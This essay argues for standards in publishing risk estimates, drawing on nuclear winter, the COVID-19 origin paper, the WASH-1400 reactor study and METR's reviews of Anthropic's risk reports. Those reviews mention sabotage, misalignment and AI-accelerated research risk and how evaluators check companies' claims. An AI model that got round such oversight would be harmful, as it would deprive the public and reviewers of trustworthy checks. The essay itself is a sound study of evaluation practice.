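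By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were arguing more about what restrictions could achieve than about the probability of extinction. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they say that precautionary restrictions on AI companies need a stronger justification than other measures. They also say such restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, because openly available models soon catch up. They prefer defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Their case against restrictions also depends on a number, how far openly available models lag behind the best ones, but researchers can measure that lag repeatedly and correct the estimate.

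## Who should review such a number, and when should it be made public?

Whatever the format, readers have to trust that someone competent has checked the number and that its authors believe it as firmly as they say. The 1983 announcement of nuclear winter and a 2020 paper on the origin of COVID-19 both damaged that trust. AI companies now pose a harder problem because they show some of their evidence only to reviewers they have approved.

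### The announcement of nuclear winter

The scientists behind the nuclear winter estimate had their work reviewed before they announced it, but the review was closed. In April 1983 about 100 invited physicists and biologists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to discuss a draft by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan (TTAPS). On 30 October Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, and a two-day public conference opened in Washington the next day. The paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December, 54 days after the magazine article. For a war of 5,000 megatons, the group calculated that temperatures over land in the Northern Hemisphere would fall to −23 °C within three weeks and stay below freezing for three months.

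Comments on the draft improved it. Brian Martin, a social scientist who studied the dispute in the 1980s, relays an account by Michael MacCracken of Lawrence Livermore. After receiving comments, the group corrected a factor of 2 error in the density of the smoke and halved the size of its standard war, from 10,000 megatons to 5,000. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted cooling stayed the same, and someone who knew only the headline result could not have known about either change.

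*Nuclear Winter*, a critique in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, accuses the group of advocacy. The conference organisers hired a public relations firm in April 1983, the month of the closed review, and the campaign eventually cost $100,000. The critique likens paid publicity before publication to trying to manipulate the stock market. But it also draws political conclusions of its own, arguing that the danger of a nuclear winter strengthens the case for neutron bombs and missile defence.

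Martin makes the more careful criticism that the group's technical choices all emphasised the worst case. Its model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, so heat from the oceans could not warm the land. The group mentioned this in the text but put the extreme results for land in the abstract and tables. In a companion paper, the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues raised the possibility of human extinction in the summary and conclusion but did not discuss it anywhere in between. Martin thinks the two sides also disagreed about what they had to prove. The proponents wanted to show that the worst case was possible, while the critics wanted an estimate of the most likely outcome. Both aims are legitimate, but readers need to know whether a number describes a possible worst case or the most likely outcome.

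The best argument for the publicity is that governments and newspapers might have ignored a quiet warning. In the mid-1970s, scientists warned that nitrogen oxides from nuclear explosions could destroy much of the ozone layer. They ran no media campaign, and few journalists took an interest. The danger became a political issue only when the journalist Jonathan Schell wrote about it in 1981. By then, according to Martin, smaller warheads had replaced the biggest bombs, which removed most of the case for massive ozone loss.

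That is a good reason to publicise a warning before the science is settled, but not to publicise it before the paper is available. It is hard to name a decision about nuclear weapons that could not have waited 54 days, and during that time most people who doubted the result had only a magazine article to examine.

Waiting for the science to settle would have taken years. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, published results from a three-dimensional model with oceans and rain. The cooling was so much milder that they compared it to autumn instead of winter. In the journal *Foreign Affairs* they gave the original apocalyptic conclusions "a vanishingly low level of probability", though they did not accept that they had refuted the basic idea. That phrase was also too confident, because later models with enough soot have again produced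 freezing summers.

Sagan proposed cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 warheads, below a supposed threshold for nuclear winter. Later researchers rejected or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold. A policy that depends on one number from a new model is likely to lose its justification when that number is first revised, even if the danger is real.

### Private doubts and public certainty

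In March 2020 *Nature Medicine* published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" by Kristian Andersen, Andrew Rambaut, Ian Lipkin, Edward Holmes and Robert Garry. They wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible", but also that more data could shift the balance of evidence. Officials and journalists widely cited the paper to argue against a laboratory leak, and the sentence about more data got much less attention.

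Emails and messages that congressional investigators and journalists later made public record what some of them thought at the time:

- On 31 January 2020 Andersen told Anthony Fauci that some features of the virus potentially looked engineered, and added that this opinion could change.
- On 2 February Rambaut wrote that an accusation of even an accidental release would cause an uproar. He suggested saying that they could not distinguish natural evolution from an escape and were content to ascribe the virus to natural processes.
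- On 4 February Jeremy Farrar, then head of the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, put Holmes at "60:40 lab side" and himself at 50:50.
- In mid-April, a month after publication, Andersen told colleagues he was still not fully convinced that nobody had grown the virus in laboratory cells.

Andersen and Garry explained the change of view to a US House subcommittee in July 2023. They said they had started with a suspicion, tested it and dropped it as evidence came in. For example, coronaviruses from pangolins had a very similar version of the part that binds to human cells, so it could evidently arise naturally. They denied that Fauci had pressed them towards a conclusion.

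This is a reasonable answer to the messages from January and early February, since scientists should change their minds and nobody has to publish a first impression. It does not explain the April message, which came after the paper was published. But that message shows only that Andersen had some doubt, because "not fully convinced" could describe someone who gives a laboratory origin a 5 percent chance or a 40 percent chance. The paper contained no probability, so outsiders cannot measure the gap between what its authors published and what they believed.

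The rule is to publish the confidence you hold. The paper could have said that its authors thought a natural origin much more likely, and listed the probability each of them would give to an accident. Rambaut's worry about the political effects was serious, since a headline such as "virologists see 20 percent chance of lab leak" could have done harm. That is a reason to consider carefully when and how to publish, or whether to publish at all, but not to express a different degree of belief. When the messages came out, the paper's firm wording made ordinary scientific doubt look like concealment.

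### Does it matter who employs the scientists?

Critics of nuclear winter have often worked at weapons laboratories and its proponents at universities. In the recent dispute over how a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would affect the climate, the Los Alamos team found little effect, while Robock, Toon and their university colleagues found a large one. Readers could easily conclude that each side finds what suits its employer.

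The pattern has many exceptions. Turco worked for a military contractor in 1983, and three of the other four TTAPS authors worked for NASA. Thompson and Schneider, who lowered the estimate of the cooling, worked at a civilian research centre. Livermore designs nuclear weapons, but its 2020 simulations produced substantial cooling when the simulated cities contained plenty of fuel.

Temperament may explain people's positions as much as employment does. Martin found that many participants had taken similar positions in earlier disputes. Ehrlich and Sagan had long stressed how fragile the environment is. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, had long attacked prophecies of environmental doom, and the physicist Fred Singer had played down the danger from supersonic aircraft before doing the same for nuclear winter. Martin does not think this makes any of them wrong. People can also report findings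 they did not expect. Paul Crutzen was known for warning about the ozone layer, but when he and John Birks modelled a nuclear war in 1982, they found no significant loss of ozone and came across the smoke problem in the process.

A Bayes factor can show how much weight to give a result from someone with a stake in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapons laboratory would report "no nuclear winter" 90 percent of the time if no winter would occur, and 60 percent of the time if one would. That report then has a Bayes factor of 90/60, or 1.5, in favor of no winter. If the laboratory instead reports a winter, the factor is 40/10, or 4, in favor of winter. A convenient result is therefore weaker evidence, but still evidence, and an inconvenient result deserves extra weight. For the same reason, a mild effect deserves extra weight when it is reported by a university scientist who has campaigned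 for disarmament.

Employers probably have more influence over which questions people study. According to Martin, Livermore looked at the climatic effects of dust from nuclear explosions in the 1960s, but nobody presented the work as important for nuclear policy. The military was more interested in blast and heat, and its scientists were less free to publish. A reviewer who looks for bias only in published papers will miss this influence, because it affects which papers get written.

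### Which mistakes does each remedy find?

A list of authors' interests tells readers where to look for mistakes, but somebody still has to find them. Four remedies are common, and they find different things:

| Remedy | What it is good at finding | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open code and data | Slips in the calculation | A bad assumption that the code applies correctly |
| Outside replication | Slips that are hard to see in someone else's code | Errors in inputs that both teams borrow |
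| Model intercomparison | The step at which models part ways | Errors that all the models share |
| Opposing teams working together | Assumptions that one side takes for granted | Anything for which neither side has evidence |

Open code is the easiest form of review to arrange, and it has a good record. It let an outsider find three errors whose correction cut the Bayes factor for two introductions of the COVID-19 virus from 60 to about 4. But rereading the code would not have revealed the main weakness of the 1983 calculation, because the program worked as intended. Finding that weakness took a different kind of model that included oceans.

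Review by opposing teams takes the most time and is the hardest to organise, but it is also the most likely to expose a choice such as the Los Alamos study's use of an Atlanta suburb to represent an Indian city. Robock's group criticised that choice in print a year after the study appeared. If the two teams had agreed on a range of fuel loads before either ran a model, the first paper could have contained the comparison that readers needed. This approach has limits. When sceptics and worried forecasters collaborated on AI risk, eight weeks of work barely moved their probabilities, though it did show that they disagreed largely about timing, which a survey would not have revealed.

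An untestable estimate should at least have open code and one reviewer who expects it to be wrong. Neither is possible if the evidence is secret.

### Evidence that outsiders may not see

The first phase of the National Academies' study of nuclear war was classified, so readers of the public 2025 report cannot check anything that rests on it. Secrecy is hard to avoid, since no government will publish its target lists. But the targets determine how much fuel would burn, which affects the estimated cooling more than any other input. As a compromise, people with clearance could publish the distribution of fuel loads across all the targets in a war plan without naming any. Modellers could then use realistic inputs without learning where the weapons would fall.

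AI companies keep secrets for commercial as well as security reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and lets them publish evidence and conclusions. It wants evaluators to have expertise, own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

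A reviewer who has access may still be unable to test what matters. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had to rely on the company's own claims about them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evaluator METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, on different terms each time. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted version and also judged whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research (METR, 2026). After Anthropic prepared changes, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still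 objected that the argument overlooked the chance of a large speed-up well before full automation. It also notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the next report, from August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

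The next review went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not ask to try those models.

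METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The lightweight review, by contrast, was published in full. Reviewers with more access can learn more, but the company then also has more to redact.

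METR also compared the August report with its private version. The public learned that AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe it was twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version, described in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

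The public wording may well have been true. The August report compared research with AI to research without it, whereas METR's doubling compares the present with the past, and METR attributes only about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and AI's contribution is a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. But "not yet by a factor of 2" gives only an upper bound, and a reader could reasonably imagine a factor of 1.3. Anthropic's own best guess was close to the bound, and Anthropic was not sure that the bound held, so its public statement was firmer than its private belief, as with the paper on the origin of COVID-19.

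The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. At twice the old pace, 16 weeks bring as much progress as more than seven months used to. Reviews that take a quarter of a year may have been fast enough in 2024, but now they are out of date by the time they are published.

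### Is the reviewer independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the rules for accountants.

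METR does meet a narrower standard. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has also twice published findings that were awkward for Anthropic.

It is not obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred in November. A fast pace invites regulation, but it might also please investors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. METR exists because its staff worry about dangerous AI, so a critic could suspect it of favouring alarming results. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. A reviewer who is surprised by the result is somewhat more believable,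 for the same reason that a weapons laboratory is more believable when it predicts a nuclear winter.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody says so.

### What an outsider can conclude

When only a reviewer has seen the evidence, an outsider learns from the reviewer's verdict, and the verdict can never be stronger than the outsider's trust in the reviewer. Suppose that a reviewer who follows the evidence endorses a true claim 98 percent of the time and a false one 2 percent of the time. For someone who trusts that reviewer completely, an endorsement has a Bayes factor of 49. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the reviewer would have endorsed the claim regardless, through poor judgement,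 loyalty or a company's choice of what to show. Then:

chance of endorsement if the claim is true = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 = 0.982

chance of endorsement if the claim is false = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.118

The factor falls to about 8, and even perfect evidence would raise it only to 10. A second reviewer who failed independently of the first would bring the combined factor to about 69, but two reviewers who receive the same selection of data from the same company are not independent.

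How much the redactions matter depends on the claim. They make surprisingly little difference to outsiders' estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic. The public part of METR's analysis uses an index that combines many AI tests, and the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) notes that other ways of analysing the tests give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR, which saw the private evidence, would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Someone using only the public evidence would reach nearly the same range, but would still rely on Anthropic for the scores of its unreleased models.

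Outsiders are much less able to judge what caused the speed-up and whether it will continue. METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80 percent of it is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the share. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. That finding bears most directly on the risk of a catastrophe, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. An outsider can reasonably treat the doubling as likely and the forecast of further acceleration as the opinion of well-informed people.

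Before the November assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, proposed a standard for such reviews in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and disagree, rather than having to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets people tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. METR says the November assessment fell short of this standard, since readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them on commercial grounds.

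Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment. That would add readers whom Anthropic did not choose, though they might not be able to interpret training data. A time limit on secrecy would help more people. If AI research is moving as fast as METR thinks, details that could help a competitor in November 2026 will be of little use a year or two later. Anthropic could promise to publish the redacted evidence after a fixed period, and METR could ask for that promise before it starts its next review. Outsiders could then check whether METR had read the evidence correctly, and so know how far to trust its next verdict.

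## What should a published estimate of AI risk contain?

Reviewers can check an estimate only if they can see what went into it. Nuclear engineers learned this in the 1970s, when the US regulator published a report on the odds of a reactor disaster, then disowned part of it just over three years later.

### The reactor study and its summary

In 1972 the US government hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk from the country's power reactors. About 60 people worked on the study for three years, at a cost of some $4 million. They used trees of component failures, the method whose completeness Weinberg doubted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. It put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at 1 in 20,000 per year. According to its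 Executive Summary, an accident that killed 1,000 people at any of 100 reactors was as unlikely as a meteor striking a US population centre. The study gave its probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five either way.

These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. By the study's figures, an accident with a yearly chance of one in a million per reactor would kill fewer than ten people early on but cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. The charts used the label "fatalities", although reviewers of the draft had repeatedly asked for "early fatalities". A footnote explained what the charts counted.

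After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound. They could not tell whether the estimate for a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain its error range was too narrow.

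Lewis and colleagues gave the example of the control rods that stop a reactor's chain reaction. The study they criticised estimated the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, given that a single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If the rods fail independently, the chance is one in a trillion. If one failure in 100 affects every rod, the chance is one in a million. The study treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, one in a billion. The ordinary average would have been one in two million, 500 times as high, and nothing known about control rods favoured either average. Lewis and colleagues wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." With so little data, they would have preferred bounds, as long as these were narrow enough to be useful.

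They accepted that the study had to rely partly on judgement, but complained that readers could not tell which numbers its authors had measured, modelled or judged. The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index. One outside reviewer's company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft, and by its count 34 remained in the final version.

Even people who thought reactors were safer than the study implied agreed that its error range was too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

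In a January policy statement, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It kept the method, and staff could use the study to compare designs or types of accident, but not as the main basis for a decision. They could send out copies only with the Lewis review attached.

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study's overall rate had implied only about a 1 to 3 percent chance of such an accident in the several hundred reactor-years of commercial operation up to then. The study's ranking of dangers proved more useful than that rate. It had listed small leaks and human error as important dangers, and Lewis's group had complained that the NRC was neglecting them. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and leaked coolant, and the operators misread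 the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

### Rules for panels of experts

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. Their medians were fairly close, but their means differed so much that the sponsors set up a committee to work out how to run such studies. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, chaired it. The committee concluded in *Recommendations for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis) that many of the main pitfalls were procedural rather than technical (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997).

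One pitfall is giving every expert equal weight regardless of the arguments. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a damaging earthquake at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for nearly all of that mean. The committee's remedy was to separate the experts' roles. An expert may argue for a theory as its proponent, but must then evaluate all the theories on their merits. An integrator turns the evaluations into a distribution that represents the views of the whole informed community, whether or not the panel agrees.

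The latest version of these rules, the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* from 2018, requires enough documentation for others to reproduce the analysis. Reviewers follow the work from the start and write a closing letter. The guidelines treat each study as a record of what was known at the time, and explain how to decide whether new evidence calls for revising it, replacing it or leaving it unchanged.

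AI researchers could easily separate the roles of advocate and evaluator. Many well-known P(doom) figures come from people who publicly argue for a theory of how AI will develop, and nobody has asked them to assess rival theories as an evaluator would. But a panel can represent its community's views perfectly and still be wrong. Seismologists can check their views against earthquake records, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

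### Standards from food safety and health

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) often lacks data on a contaminant or a plant disease and has to ask experts. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) warns that people's unaided judgements of unknown quantities are often biased. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) lists the three standard methods EFSA teaches, along with a lighter version. In the Sheffield method, experts discuss the question until they agree on what an impartial observer would believe. In the Delphi method, they answer anonymously over several rounds. Cooke's method weights experts by how well they answer test questions.

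EFSA's *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* tells assessors to combine as many uncertainties as they can into a range with a probability, then describe in words the ones they cannot quantify, so readers learn what the range omits.

Two checklists from public health cover calculated estimates. In 2016, a group convened by the World Health Organization published GATHER, which has 18 items for estimates such as a country's child mortality. Authors must say which sources of uncertainty they left out and, if they are updating an earlier figure, why it changed. EPIFORGE, published in 2021, has 19 items for epidemic forecasts, including a comparison of the model with a simple benchmark where possible. The AI tournament's forecasters did only as well as one such benchmark, a rule predicting no change.

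Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed NUSAP, a scheme for numbers whose quality is in doubt. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are familiar from any measurement. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the number is. The pedigree grades how people produced it, typically from 0 to 4 on questions such as how directly the data measure the quantity and whether anyone has validated the result. METR's time horizons would score fairly well on both questions, while a P(doom) would score 0 for validation. The grades are themselves judgements, but they would stop a reader from treating the two numbers as equally solid.

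### What AI reports contain in 2026

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, commits the companies that sign it to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk from their most advanced models. The estimates can be words such as "moderate". The companies must also report to the EU's AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. This is one of the code's best requirements, but the public may see only a summary of the report.

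Anthropic's August 2026 risk report likewise called the catastrophic risk from its models low, but the more informative figures on AI's contribution to research were in a private version that METR reviewed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assessed the state of the evidence on loss of control but gave no probability. Surveys such as LEAP, by contrast, define the event and the date precisely, but a table of medians shows little of the evidence behind each answer.

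One recent company statement did make its basis clear. Under Anthropic's safety policy, either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. Tests of current models alone would therefore not refute the claim. Anthropic did not concede that its existing models had already met the threshold, which METR had found plausible five days earlier. The statement would have been better if it had also given the expected speed-up's date, size and probability.

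### A short standard

Drawing on these rules and on the disputes over nuclear winter, the AMOC and COVID-19, a published estimate of AI risk should give:

- The exact event and the date by which it would happen. LEAP's medians for one kind of catastrophe ran from 0.08 to 10 percent, depending on the date and the pace of progress.
- The method, including the rule for combining answers. Two common rules turned the same pair of views into 12.6 percent and 1.8 percent.
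- Which inputs are measurements and which are judgements. Other people can repeat only the measurements.
- Every individual answer, without names if the experts prefer. A median of 5 percent can come from ten people who agree or from two hostile camps.
- The input that matters most, and the result for other defensible values of it. Two teams disagreed about a whole nuclear winter mainly because they started the soot at different heights.
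- An allowance for model error, or a plain statement that there is none. The interval for the collapse of the AMOC left out the chance that its equation was wrong.
- What would change the number, and by how much. Others can then hold the forecasters to it.
- The interests of the authors, experts and funders, and who chose the experts. Readers need these to judge whether the same people would have published the opposite result.
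- Earlier versions, with the reason for each change. Carlsmith published a higher total without showing which of the six steps had changed.

### "A 10% chance of AI catastrophe", in full

The entry below shows what a forecaster could publish instead of that phrase. All its figures, and the panel itself, are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and date | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, starting before 2051 |
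| Estimate | 10% |
| Method | Chance of rapid AI progress by 2035 (50%) × risk if it is rapid (18%) + chance that it is not (50%) × risk in that case (2%); each input is the average of ten experts' answers |
| Measured inputs | None |
| Judged inputs | All three; the experts had seen AI test results up to November 2026 |
| Individual answers for the risk if progress is rapid | 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30, 50 and 60% |
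| Other way to combine those ten answers | The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.4%, and a total of 5.7% |
| Input that matters most | The risk if progress is rapid. The lower five answers average 3%, for a total of 2.5%; the upper five average 33%, for a total of 17.5% |
| Model error | 20% chance that the method is badly wrong, in which case the risk could be 1–30%; the total becomes 8–14% |
| What would change it | Whether AI completes a year-long research project unaided by the end of 2030 (40% likely). If so, rapid progress becomes 80% likely and the total 14.8%; if not, 30% and 6.8% |
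| Interests | Four experts work for AI companies; a charity concerned about AI risk paid for the study and chose the 40 people invited, of whom ten answered |
| Versions | Version 2, December 2026. Version 1 gave 7%; moving the deadline from 2045 to 2050 added 1 point and new answers added 2 |

A reader can check some of this without knowing anything about AI. The research project has a 40 percent chance of success, so today's estimate should be 0.4 × 14.8 + 0.6 × 6.8 = 10 percent. If the sum were 13 percent, the experts' answers would contradict one another.

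The entry also shows weaknesses that can't be seen from "10%" alone. Three quarters of the people invited did not answer, and the experts who answered fall into two groups whose average estimates for a world of rapid progress differ by a factor of 11. The allowance for model error, which uses the formula from Ord and colleagues, may count some doubts twice if the experts had already adjusted their answers for surprises. The organisers should have asked the experts whether they had done this.

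Most people will read only one sentence of any such report, just as most readers of the reactor study saw only its summary. That sentence should therefore show how much the experts disagree: "Ten experts put the chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 10 percent on average, but the lower half of their answers to the key question implies 2.5 percent and the upper half implies 17.5 percent."

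### What the standard would cost

A full entry takes work, and experts' time is scarce. Most of the cybersecurity specialists whom Murray and colleagues approached did not take part. If every estimate needed a full entry, people with honest but rough opinions might stop giving them, leaving only organisations with staff and money to publish numbers. EFSA and the earthquake rules both match the effort to the stakes. A researcher who gives a P(doom) in an interview could state just the event, the date and whether the number comes from a calculation or a hunch, while a company that relies on an estimate to justify releasing a model should supply a full entry.

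A more serious danger is that the format gives guesses false authority. Ten people's guesses look more like engineering in a table with decimals. The reactor study had eleven appendices, and when it came out the NRC praised it as an "objective and meaningful estimate" of the risk. The words "Measured inputs: None" help, but many readers will skip them. A rule like the NRC's later one offers better protection because it limits what people can do with the number. An AI company could likewise use an entry to compare two safeguards within the same model, where some errors cancel, but not cite the total as proof that the risk is acceptable. That comparison still fails if one safeguard mainly affects a danger that the model leaves out.

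People can also satisfy a checklist without improving the estimate. An author could write "model error: considered", or publish every answer from a panel chosen for its views. The reactor study's staff added an appendix of replies to comments, yet the outside reviewer still counted those 34 deficiencies. Each item should require a number or an admission that there is none, and a reviewer should be free to refuse the closing letter.

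Unlike the estimates, the standard is easy to test. Researchers could give one group of officials only the figure "10%" and another the full entry, then ask both groups what evidence the experts had, how far they disagreed and what would change their minds. If the second group answered no more accurately, the extra work would be hard to justify.
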